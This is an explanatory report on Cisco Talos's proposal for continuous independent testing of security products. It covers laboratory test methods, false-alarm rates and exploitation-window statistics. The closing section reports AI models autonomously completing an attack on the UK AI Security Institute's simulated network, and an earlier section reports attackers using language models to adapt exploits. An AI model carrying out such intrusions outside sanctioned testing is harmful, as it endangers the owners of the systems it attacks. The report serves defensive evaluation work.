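# Cisco Talos's proposal for continuous independent testing of security products

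## What is independent testing of security products?

Independent testing of security products is the evaluation of firewalls, antivirus programs, email filters and similar tools by a body that neither makes nor buys them. Companies and households buy these products to prevent, detect or stop attacks on their computers. Testing laboratories attack the products under controlled conditions and publish the results, usually in separate rounds, some yearly and some every two months. On 1 December 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, proposed a different model called "continuous independent assurance", meaning outside testing that goes on over time (Liles, 2026, *The times, they are a-changing*).

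### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weaknesses in an organisation's security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The vendor (the product's maker) responds with a patch, a change to the software that "removes or reduces a vulnerability" (Brooklyn College, *Information Security*). The exploit still works until the customer installs the patch, and part of a security product's job is to protect the customer until then. Many attacks need no vulnerability, because a user downloads and runs malware (software written to do harm).

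A firewall controls which traffic may pass between a network and the outside world. Early firewalls used simple lists of rules. A "next-generation" firewall also decrypts traffic to inspect the contents, identifies which application sent it, and blocks exploits and malware, according to *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance* (Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman, 2023). Endpoint protection runs on an individual computer, or "endpoint", and monitors its files and programs. Its familiar form is antivirus software, which CISA's *Explore Terms*, a US government glossary, defines as a program that monitors a computer or network for the major types of malicious code and prevents or contains incidents. Endpoint products for businesses often add tools that let security staff search for threats and choose what to block themselves.

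A security product can notice an attack (detection) without making it fail (prevention), as when it raises an alert that nobody reads. Under the *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* of the laboratory AV-Comparatives, a product has protected a computer only if the malware is not running and has changed nothing on the system. A product earns no credit for a pop-up that asks the user whether running malware may connect to the internet.

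A false alarm, or false positive, happens when a product treats something harmless as an attack, for instance by blocking a company's own payroll program.

### Why buyers rely on outside tests

When there is no attack, a good security product and a useless one look much the same, since neither has anything to report. An attack can reveal the difference, but the buyer may never learn of one that the product missed. The vendor knows more, but has an obvious reason to overstate how well the product works. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of laboratories and vendors, said in a statement, "Product developers routinely make bold claims about the capabilities of their products." Sophos, itself a vendor, reproduced the statement in *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017).

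Buyers could in principle run the tests themselves, but Dan Basile, the security chief of a Texas A&M University System campus, told Lemos (2022) in *What Every Enterprise Should Know About Security Product Testing* that nobody has time to do this for every vendor. Basile uses outside tests to check whether a product meets the basic requirements and spends his remaining time on the campus's specific needs. John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, estimated for Lemos that only about 10% of companies read test reports and try products out before choosing, while the rest rely on analysts' rankings. This is one expert's guess from 2022, but it suggests that many buyers get test results second-hand or not at all.

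Vendors have a use for outside tests too. AMTSO points out that they can reveal problems that a developer's internal testing missed.

### A laboratory test from start to finish

The AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation has tested endpoint protection for Windows since 2020. Its 2026 series has six rounds, each planned to last a full calendar month. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), the plan for the series, gives enough detail to follow a single piece of malware through the test.

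For its tests, AVLab first gathers web addresses that lead to malware. Its system does this several times a day, using public lists and honeypots, which are decoy machines set out for attackers to find. The system discards files that have gone offline, files that do not run on Windows, and exact duplicates, which it identifies by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a slightly altered copy of an old virus counts as new.

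Each remaining file then runs for nine minutes on a machine with no protection. An algorithm with more than 100 rules checks the logs for signs of harm, such as encrypting files, changing the settings that start programs automatically, or launching hidden scripts. AVLab keeps the files that show such signs and deletes the rest, so that it doesn't penalise a product for ignoring a file that does no harm. This tends to exclude malware that stays inactive for longer than nine minutes, and some malware waits several hours, according to AVLab's *Methods of carrying out automatic tests*.

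AVLab then installs the latest version of each product on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, with Windows 11 Pro, 12 GB of memory and a constant internet connection so that the product can consult its vendor's servers. AVLab usually keeps the default settings, but a vendor may ask for stricter ones, and AVLab then discloses the change. Sophos argues in its principles for third-party testing that a laboratory should configure all products optimally or in an equivalent way, for example by leaving every one on its defaults. In the January round, according to AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026), a business product from Elastic had every shield in blocking mode, while one from WatchGuard ran on default settings with browser protection. Any difference between their scores may therefore reflect their settings as well as the products themselves.

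These machines run unattended, so AVLab sets each product to handle threats automatically. Every midnight the machines start up, download updates for up to an hour, restart and shut down. AVLab then takes a snapshot, a saved copy of each machine's complete state.

The attack begins when all the machines download the same file at the same moment, from its real web address, through an ordinary browser. (The browser is Opera in the January report and in one passage of the plan, but Firefox in other passages of the plan.) If a product blocks the file in the browser or as it is saved to disk, the system records this and stops testing that product on that file. Otherwise, the system moves the file to another folder, which gives the product a second chance to block it, and then runs it. Nine minutes later, the system collects the logs and searches them for signs that the product intervened and for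 signs of infection. It then restores every machine to its earlier state and moves on to the next file. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2018) classes this kind of procedure, which exposes a computer to a live threat, as more realistic than scanning stored files but more complex to run.

Each file leaves one of three marks against each product:

- "Pre-launch": the product blocked the malware before it ran.
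- "Post-launch": the malware ran, and the product then stopped it.
- "Fail": the malware infected the system.

AVLab also measures Remediation Time, the number of seconds a product takes to deal with an incident after the file arrives through the browser. It records the average, longest and shortest times for the round. To earn AVLab's top certificate, a product must stop 99.6% of the samples; the threshold was 99% until 2025. The plan is to use hundreds of samples a month. With 500 samples, the old threshold allowed five failures and the new one allows two, so a single contested file can determine whether a product earns the certificate.

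AVLab sends vendors data after a test round ends. A vendor then has ten days to dispute a sample and two weeks to comment. If both sides agree, AVLab may remove the sample, withhold the product's results or publish them under an anonymous name. Vendors that pay a fee receive more detailed data.

Under the plan, AVLab publishes its reports once the parties have settled all disputes. The reports show at what stage each product stopped the malware, how long remediation took, and the settings used. AVLab gives logs and screenshots of individual failures only to the vendor concerned, on request. AMTSO also collects formal comments on how the laboratory ran the test. AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026) lists the comment period for the January test as 19 to 26 February. AVLab's report on the January results is dated 18 February.

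### Why the false alarm rate matters

Every file that AVLab sends through this procedure is malicious. Neither its plan nor its longer methodology describes a run with harmless files. In principle, a product that blocked every download would score 100% and meet the certificate threshold.

Other laboratories also test products on clean files. AV-Comparatives collects its own set and runs it through the products just as it does malware. Under the rules in its *Details of False Alarms* (2026), several alarms about one application count as one, and alarms about highly questionable tools, such as programs for cracking software licences, do not count. The laboratory lowers a product's score if it raises more than ten false alarms, reasoning that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor that accepts false alarms in exchange. Nobody can collect every legitimate file, so a product's count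 means little by itself, but it can usefully be compared with the counts of other products tested on the same set. In March 2026 the counts ranged from 2 to 54. AV-Comparatives also adjusted the awards of products with many false alarms in its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026).

Firewall tests use harmless traffic instead of clean files. In the method Balarajah and colleagues describe, the tester loads the firewall with ordinary web traffic, at 45% of its maximum rate for unencrypted pages plus 45% of its maximum rate for encrypted ones. At the same time, the test equipment sends exploits, at a recommended rate of ten per second. One condition for a valid result is that the firewall raises no false alarms about the ordinary traffic.

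Some invented figures show how much this step can change the picture. Suppose that three products each meet 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless files.

| Product | Attacks blocked | Harmless files blocked | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 105 | 90% |
| B | 99 | 500 | 599 | 17% |
| C (blocks everything) | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% |

A ranking by detection rate alone would put C first and A last, even though C is useless and about five in six of B's alarms are wrong. B stops four more attacks than A but also blocks 490 more harmless files. Some buyers might accept that trade, for instance if a single successful attack would be ruinous, but they need both numbers to consider it.

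The last column also depends on how common attacks are. The share of alarms that are real is *dA* / (*dA* + *fH*), where *d* is the share of attacks that a product blocks, *f* is the share of harmless files that it blocks, and *A* and *H* are the numbers of attacks and harmless files. The table assumes one attack for every 100 harmless files. With one for every 10,000, which is probably closer to what an office computer encounters, only about 9% of product A's alarms would be real, even with the same *d* and *f*. A false alarm rate that looks negligible in a laboratory can therefore be a burden in an office. AV-Comparatives notes that even one customer's report of a false alarm can create significant engineering work for a vendor, and that false alarms sometimes lead to lost data or unavailable systems.

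### Who tests, and who writes the rules

Product testing began as a sideline of computer magazines such as *Byte* and *PC Magazine* in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Lemos, specialised testing companies took over as products grew more complex and magazine budgets shrank. These laboratories run the machines, carry out the attacks and issue scores or certificates. Many are commercial and sell services such as certification and technical advice to the vendors whose products they test. AVLab is a foundation, but it also charges for some services.

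MITRE is a nonprofit corporation that does research and development for the US government. It maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE tests products by reproducing, in sequence, the typical steps of a known group of attackers or type of attack. AVLab instead sends products hundreds of unrelated files. MITRE invites vendors and others to advise on how to design the exercises and what to measure.

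AMTSO writes rules for security product tests that others run. It was founded in 2008, is also a nonprofit, and has over 60 member organisations from the security and testing industries. AMTSO explains that under its Testing Protocol Standard, a laboratory writes a test plan and notifies the vendors before the test starts. The vendors can point out flaws in the design and comment again after the test. AMTSO then checks whether the laboratory met the requirements and posts the outcome. A vendor may register as a "participant", which gives it guaranteed rights in return for certain commitments. In AVLab's 2026 series, two vendors registered as participants and the other 14 are only "included".

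AMTSO stresses that this process is not an endorsement of any particular test. It confirmed the first four rounds of AVLab's series as compliant, although AVLab's plan does not include a run with harmless files. Compliance is evidence that a laboratory announced and conducted its test openly, but buyers still have to check what the test covered.

NetSecOPEN, a consortium of network security vendors and testing laboratories, does comparable work for network equipment such as firewalls. It goes further than AMTSO in prescribing how to carry out the measurements. Its members wrote the firewall testing method in Balarajah and colleagues, which NetSecOPEN (2023) announced as the replacement for one from 2003. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published the method for information, not as a standard. Accredited laboratories, including the German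 company EANTC, carry out the certification tests. EANTC's *NetSecOPEN* lists the measurements the company offers, including how many connections a firewall can open per second and how much delay it adds. NetSecOPEN first requires the product to block attacks under load, then locks its settings and measures its speed, so a vendor cannot get a faster result by switching off protection. The contributors to the method include a Ryan Liles, and Talos published its proposal under the same name in December 2026.

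## What did Talos propose, and what did it leave open?

Ryan Liles helps Cisco's product teams find outside testers. In an interview that Talos published, he told Amy Ciminnisi that he works with the teams behind every Cisco product that relies on Talos's threat research, including the firewall, email and endpoint products. Cisco can call its products the best, he said, but "no one's going to take our word for it". He used to work at NSS Labs, which tested security products, and got his job at Cisco through contacts he made there. Cisco has a commercial stake in how laboratories run these tests. When a laboratory obtains a Cisco product without Cisco's involvement and publishes a poor result, Liles discusses with the laboratory whether it set the product up correctly and whether its method had flaws.

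Liles's post of 1 December 2026 has three paragraphs and about 130 words. It introduces a longer paper, which he describes as a study of existing testing practice and a proposal for a future model called continuous independent assurance. Everything credited to Talos's proposal below comes from the post.

### The argument for more outside testing

As premises and a conclusion, the argument in the post runs as follows:

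- AI agents change how people discover vulnerabilities, validate them and turn them into weapons.
- AI can reduce both the expertise and the effort that an attack requires.
- Exploitation windows are shrinking as agents become more capable, and organisations face growing pressure to keep up.
- Therefore, independent evaluation matters more than ever.

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools. An exploitation window is the time defenders have to act between a vulnerability becoming known and attackers using it.

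Suppose the maker of a web program announces a flaw on Monday. An attacker has to locate the flaw in the code, confirm that outsiders can reach it, write an exploit, and adjust it until it works on real servers. This might take a skilled person several days. An agent can write a version, run it, read the error message and try again without supervision. If that gives an unskilled attacker a working exploit by Tuesday, customers who planned to install the patch at the weekend could be attacked before they do.

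Two days after the post, *The Good Chocolate* (Burton, 2026), a Talos newsletter, summarised what researchers learned from more than 6,000 files on an exposed server used by an attacker they call UAT-10147. The attacker had scanned more than 650,000 internet-facing systems with limited results, but did much better when it used language models to quickly revise exploit scripts for particular known flaws, for instance in the website software WordPress. This supports the claim that AI reduces the effort of an attack. It is weaker evidence about finding flaws, because these were already public. Burton also gives no times, so readers cannot judge whether the exploitation window shrank.

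The post contains no data, so the claim about shrinking windows needs checking against figures from elsewhere. Even if all the premises are true, they are about attackers, and the argument still has to connect them to its conclusion about tests.

One plausible connection is that test results now go out of date sooner. A score describes how one version of a product performed against the attacks a laboratory chose in a particular period. If attackers change their methods every few weeks, a spring score is a less reliable guide to the product's performance in autumn than it once was. This would also explain why Talos wants continuous testing rather than stricter annual tests. Liles does not state this step in the post, and it could be wrong. If the products that did well against last year's attacks also do well against this year's, an annual score remains a good guide however quickly attackers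 change their methods.

### Three jobs for outside tests

According to Liles, independent evaluation can assess how well products work in "representative customer environments", meaning networks like those where customers use them. AVLab tests each product alone on a Windows machine. A hospital might also have scanners that nobody can update, products from several security vendors, and a long list of exceptions that staff added after false alarms. A product that stops an attack on AVLab's machine could miss it in the hospital. The post does not specify whose networks count as representative, and a test built around a hospital may not be much use to a small accountancy firm.

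Outside tests can also check whether "implemented fixes" work. The phrase might refer to a vendor's update to a security product that missed an attack, or to a patch for a flaw in some other program. In either case, testers check the fix by attacking again. A useful retest includes close variants of the original attack, because a fix might stop only the exact original. For example, if a product missed a malicious file, its vendor could pass an identical retest by adding the file's hash to a blocklist, but a copy with one changed byte would still get through.

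The remaining job is to measure how quickly defences respond to an attack and contain it. The post leaves open when the clock should start, which heavily affects the result. Suppose an intruder enters a network at 10:00, and the security product raises an alert at 10:40 and disconnects the infected computer at 10:45. The containment time is 45 minutes from the start of the attack but only five minutes from detection, and a vendor would prefer to advertise the shorter time. The post also leaves open whether "defences" includes people. If an employee has to approve the disconnection, the test partly measures how quickly the customer's staff answer an alert.

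### Adaptive testing and repeatable evidence

The post mentions two design ideas for the new model, adaptive testing and repeatable evidence, without defining them. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes its next step based on how the product responds. AVLab's procedure is not adaptive in this sense, because a blocked file ends the attack. A real intruder would probably try something else, such as hiding the same program in a password-protected archive, or logging in with a stolen password and using no malware. An adaptive test would include those further attempts, so it could show whether a product stops the intruder or only the first attempt.

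AI agents seem well suited to playing this kind of attacker, but in the post Liles discusses them only as part of the threat and does not say whether testers should use them.

Evidence is repeatable if the results are recorded in enough detail for another party to rerun the test and compare outcomes. The record would need at least the product's version and settings, each step of the attack, and the time of each response. Such records would help in the disputes that Liles handles for Cisco. If Cisco believes a laboratory set up a firewall wrongly, the two sides could rerun the attack with corrected settings and see whether the result changes. The records would also help a buyer see whether a product has improved since the last test.

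The two ideas pull against each other, since an attacker that reacts to each product gives every product a somewhat different test.

### What the post leaves undecided

Liles writes that research is still needed "to establish what works and what it costs to sustain". Talos is therefore proposing continuous independent assurance as something to investigate, and does not yet claim to know whether it produces better information than periodic tests or whether anyone can afford it.

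"Continuous" could mean testing every day, after every product update, or whenever a serious new exploit appears. If products were tested after every update, one that updates nightly would need 365 tests a year, and a firewall with quarterly releases would need four. The post does not specify who would choose the attacks, who would pay, or whether laboratories would publish failures before the vendor had a chance to fix them. Cisco also does not commit in the post to submitting its own products.

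A search on 5 December 2026, four days after publication, turned up no published response to the proposal.

### Cisco's earlier position

*Shields up*, Cisco's June 2026 guide for customers, already contained much of the reasoning about attackers. By then Cisco had worked with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two AI models available only to selected organisations. It concluded that such capabilities, if widely available, would probably bring a "dramatic lowering in the skill floor" for certain kinds of exploitation. More people could then carry out attacks, and they would have more vulnerabilities and exploits to choose from. Cisco also predicted that AI-driven attacks would shorten the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it to "minutes or seconds".

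These were forecasts based on what the models could do. The real incidents Cisco listed were less dramatic, and included scripts and a malware toolkit that attackers had probably written with a language model's help, more convincing scam emails, and a possible deepfake video of a chief executive. By December, Liles was writing that the windows were already shrinking.

The remedies in the guide differ from the one in the post. Cisco advised customers to install patches quickly, strengthen their login procedures, replace equipment that no longer receives updates, and automate the detection and containment of attacks. It also described testing its own products against the capabilities of advanced AI models and adding AI scenarios to its red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The guide does not mention outside laboratories. A reader could therefore agree with Talos about attackers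 and still think faster patching should be the next spending priority. The two approaches are compatible, but the case for independent testing depends on what it adds to the measures Cisco had already recommended. Liles's remark to Ciminnisi suggests one answer, that buyers have little reason to trust a vendor's tests of its own products.

In the guide, Cisco recommends using "digital twins", simulated copies of a working network, to check updates without risk to the real one. An outside laboratory might use the same technique to build the representative environments that Liles has in mind.

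Another of Cisco's positions could make fix verification harder. Vendors usually give each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own entry in a catalogue called CVE. Cisco argues that AI will find too many flaws for this to continue, and wants to prioritize severe vulnerabilities while including minor fixes in routine releases. It sees an advantage in no longer giving attackers a detailed guide to what was wrong. But outside laboratories would lose the same information, so to check a minor fix they would have to work out what had changed or ask the vendor whose work they were checking.

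### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies and organisations signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Cisco was one of the signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026).

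*100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) explains that the letter's signatories use "defenders' window" to mean the time left to strengthen defences before such attacks become common. The window in Talos's post is an exploitation window, which concerns a single vulnerability, and a new one opens with each flaw that becomes known.

The signatories asked security companies to test defences continuously against "frontier cyber capabilities", meaning roughly what the most advanced AI models can do in an attack. They also proposed three measures of progress, which resemble the three jobs in the post.

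| Measures in the letter published by OpenAI | Jobs for independent evaluation, from Liles |
|---|---|
| How many organisations have protection | How well products work in representative customer environments |
| How quickly defenders contain attacks | How quickly defences respond to and contain an attack |
| Whether fixes work | Whether implemented fixes work |

The items on containment and fixes are almost the same. The items in the top row differ more, because the number of customers a product has doesn't show how good it is. The letter also leaves the measuring to security companies and their partners, whereas Liles wants independent evaluators to do it.

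Cisco signed the letter three months before Talos published the post, so Liles may well have had it in mind. But he does not mention it, and speed of containment and success of repairs are obvious things for anyone in the field to measure, so the similarity alone does not show that the letter influenced the post.

Critics of the letter focused on its lack of obligations. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. In a CyberScoop commentary, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, Smith (2026) agreed that defenders are running short of time but objected that without measurable targets nobody could tell whether the initiative had failed. He added that many of the signatories sell AI-based defences to the same customers they were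 warning. Talos's post also contains no target or date, although that is easier to excuse in a proposal that calls for more research.

John Gallagher of Viakoo, which secures industrial systems and connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that repairs in critical infrastructure proceed at a "glacial" pace because operators have to negotiate maintenance periods and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. So a laboratory could confirm that a fix works while many of the plants that need it remain exposed.

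Smith suggested that buyers ask vendors about the letter's measures when a contract comes up for renewal. They could ask for this year's and last year's median containment time and 95th percentile, the time within which the vendor contains 95% of attacks. The 95th percentile matters because the median can be four minutes even if one attack in twenty lasts all day. Buyers could also ask how often the vendor retests its fixes and how many failed the first check. Smith said that almost nobody reports whether fixes work.

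Under Smith's plan, the answers on containment would come from the vendor's own records. These cover real attacks on customers, which a laboratory can only imitate, but the vendor decides what counts as an attack and when timing starts. Independent tests of the kind Talos proposes could apply the same definitions to every vendor, but they would cover far fewer attacks, so a buyer would have reason to ask for both sets of figures.

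## Are attackers exploiting flaws faster, and is AI the reason?

Attackers now exploit some flaws much sooner after disclosure than they did in 2018, but the evidence that they sped up further in 2026 is mixed. Most of the measured drop in the time between disclosure and exploitation came before AI agents could complete an attack on even a weakly defended test network, so it must have other causes. The best evidence that AI speeds up attacks dates from autumn 2026, too late to appear in most of the figures.

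### How researchers measure the window

Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation. If a vendor discloses a flaw on 10 March and the first known attack is on 24 March, the time to exploit is 14 days. The number is negative if the attack came before disclosure. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because defenders had zero days of warning.

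Attackers may have started earlier than anyone knows. If, in this example, they had been using the flaw unnoticed since 3 March, the true figure would be −7 days. If better monitoring had caught an attack on 12 March, the recorded figure would have been 2 days, 12 days shorter, even though the attackers did nothing differently. Far more companies look for exploitation now than in 2018, so some of the recorded fall probably comes from earlier detection.

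Disclosure can mean the release of a patch, a public warning, or the publication of a CVE entry. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some vendors issue a warning before the CVE entry appears, and attackers exploit the flaw in between. Such a flaw looks like a zero-day if disclosure is dated from the CVE entry, even though defenders had a warning.

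Real zero-days can also greatly lower an average. If attackers first exploit four flaws 5 days after the patch and a fifth 60 days before it, the mean time to exploit is −8 days, while the median is 5 days. The mean is negative even though customers had 5 days to install the patch for four of the five flaws.

### The decline since 2018

Google, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins, has published the latest multi-year figures from an established research source on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. It counts from the patch's release, so a negative mean indicates that exploitation came before the patch on average. The mean time to exploit was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For years in between, *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a compilation on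 a personal website, gives 44 days for 2020, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes the −7 to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", which is reasonable if "routinely" means "often". xm4ch1ne goes further and describes the negative values as medians, which would mean that attackers start using at least half of exploited flaws before the patch is released. But Google calls its figure a mean, and a minority of long-running zero-days could be enough to make a mean negative.

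When an attack comes before the patch, patching quickly doesn't help, and the customer depends on security products and other safeguards, which is a reason to test those products well. But Help Net Security reports that, in the 2025 break-ins where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, they used exploits in only 32% and tricked somebody over the telephone in another 11%. A test programme built entirely around new exploits would therefore miss the methods used in most break-ins.

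Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same quantity from the date of the CVE entry, reports a much steeper fall. Its median is 771 days for 2018, 68 for 2021, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. The site sets negative values to zero before taking the median, so the figure can't fall further.

There are two reasons to distrust the size of this drop. First, jericho (2026) points out in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. A flaw that attackers used that year but that was first recorded in 2021 enters the series at about three years. Second, the site appears to group flaws by year of disclosure, and a flaw disclosed in 2025 can't yet have a time to exploit of 771 days. Slower cases will join the 2025 group later and raise its median. The 2026 group contained only 44 flaws, all necessarily exploited soon after disclosure, with a mean of 2.4 days.

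### The first half of 2026

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. The median time from CVE entry to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The report groups flaws by when the exploitation came to light, so it includes slow cases and its median is much longer than Zero Day Clock's.

Other figures in the same analysis don't suggest a speed-up. Attackers had exploited 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of the CVE entry, compared with 28.93% in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the 2024 share at 23.6%, so 2025 may have been a high year. Attackers exploited roughly 200 newly published flaws within 31 days, about as many as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

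The median could have fallen even if attackers weren't working faster. Vendors and researchers published 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, so attackers had more recent ones to choose from. Even if attackers chose at random, the flaws they exploited would be younger on average. Garrity's data can't separate this effect from a real gain in speed.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. VulnCheck's count, which covers a broader group of flaws, grew by only 15% that year, to 884. Attackers may have concentrated on serious flaws, or researchers may have looked harder for attacks on them.

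Garrity also found that attackers exploited flaws in security tools, including Microsoft Defender and Trend Micro's Apex One, faster than flaws in most other kinds of software. Cisco was among the network equipment makers whose products had newly exploited flaws. Intruders can therefore get in through a security product itself, and a laboratory won't discover this by counting the attacks the product blocks.

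### CrowdStrike's 88%

The most widely repeated figure on speed comes from the *2026 Threat Hunting Report* by CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint protection and watches for intrusions on its customers' networks. Some flaws have a public proof of concept, which is a demonstration of an exploit, often with working code. From January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed against such flaws came within 48 hours of the proof of concept's release.

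This figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited. Suppose researchers publish proofs of concept for 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 100 of them, 88 within 48 hours. The figure would be 88%, even though only 8.8% of the flaws with a proof of concept were exploited within 48 hours. The calculation excludes flaws without a proof of concept.

SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reported instead that attackers weaponise 88% of vulnerabilities within 48 hours of disclosure, largely because of AI. This extends the figure to all vulnerabilities and counts the 48 hours from disclosure rather than from the publication of a proof of concept. If a proof of concept appears three weeks after the patch, customers have had three weeks and two days to install the patch by the end of those 48 hours. CrowdStrike also wrote that the pattern "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", although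 it expects those models to shorten the times further.

Public exploit code can spread quickly, as a Linux flaw disclosed on 29 April shows. A researcher released a proof of concept the same day, and CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the exploit the next day. It also found a group linked to Belarus using the exploit just over 20 hours after disclosure. About 94% of the events in the first 24 hours were people testing the public code. Early "exploitation" can therefore include a lot of activity that never becomes a serious intrusion, though the Belarus-linked group's activity shows that some of it does.

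CrowdStrike doesn't specify in its summary whether the 88% is a share of flaws or of individual attacks. If it is a share of attacks, a few popular flaws could account for most of it. For example, after the disclosure of the React2Shell flaw, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days.

Comparing the figure with earlier editions of the report cannot establish a trend either. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that those editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition also counts automated attacks. Automated attacks are probably faster, so including them could by itself raise the share.

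### Talos's own figures

Seven weeks before Liles's post, Talos published statistics that make the situation look less alarming. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, Rosendahl (2026) compared published flaws with additions to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US government's list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. Published flaws were up 105% in a year, to more than 70,000 by the end of September, while additions to the catalogue were up 37%, after a rise of 30% the year before.

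Additions to the list rose to 1.37 times their level a year earlier, while published flaws rose to 2.05 times theirs. There were therefore about a third fewer additions per published flaw (1.37 / 2.05 ≈ 0.67). VulnCheck's broader list shows a similar decline. Its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, a fall of about a quarter.

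Rosendahl also looked at 2026 flaws that were added to the list on the day they were published. They made up 29%, about two percentage points more than in 2025. A third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier, which meant that many attackers were still getting in through old flaws that customers had failed to patch. Rosendahl advised against both panicking and relaxing.

Microsoft's monthly updates show where many of the new flaws come from. Until June they averaged about 100 advisories, according to Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, another Talos post, written with Yves Younan. July's update fixed 570 flaws and August's about 620, by the figures in Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*. The next two releases were larger still:

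| Microsoft release | Advisories | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 975 | 3 | 0.3% |
| October 2026 | 1,415 | 1 | 0.07% |

Dontje attributes the surge to AI models searching decades of old code, and expects it to subside once they have worked through the backlog.

The last two columns count only exploitation known at the time. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) dates the October figure to 13 October, the day of the release. Nobody had yet had time to build an exploit by studying the patch, the kind of attack that Talos and others expect AI to speed up. The one flaw counted as exploited was under attack before the patch came out.

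CISA's list has a similar delay, since the agency adds a flaw only when it has evidence of an attack. The list also misses many exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 61 of the year's newly exploited flaws on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Hinton adds that the list counts distinct flaws, so one that attackers use against 10,000 companies counts the same as one they use against a single company. The number of attacks could therefore multiply without much change in Talos's figures.

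### How both sets of figures can be true

CrowdStrike measures how soon attackers exploit the flaws they choose, while Talos compares the number of flaws exploited with the number published. Some partly invented figures show how exploitation can get faster even as the share of published flaws that are exploited falls. The growth from year 1 to year 2 matches Talos's percentages, and the 88% is CrowdStrike's figure, applied to every exploited flaw for simplicity.

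| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 10,000 | 20,500 |
| Flaws exploited | 100 | 137 |
| Flaws exploited within 48 hours | 50 | 121 |
| Exploited flaws as a share of all flaws | 1.0% | 0.67% |
| Fast cases as a share of exploited flaws | 50% | 88% |

A given flaw is less likely to be exploited in year 2 than in year 1. But a company that runs all this software faces more than twice as many flaws that attackers will exploit within two days, and it has to find them among twice as many published flaws. Its patching plan should account for both the fourth and fifth rows, because using only the fourth would make it too relaxed and using only the fifth would make it rush to patch everything.

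For security products, exploited flaws matter more than published ones, because most published flaws never lead to attacks. The 37% rise is therefore a better guide than the 105% rise to how much more a testing laboratory would have to cover. It is still substantial growth, and it follows a 30% rise the year before.

### What AI agents can do in a test network

On 1 December 2026, the day of Liles's post, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published the strongest evidence so far that agents can carry out an attack alone. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI gave this network stronger security controls than an earlier range and did not plant a way in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become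 the first model to complete the earlier range, which represented a small, weakly defended company.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The results appear in Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

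| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer.

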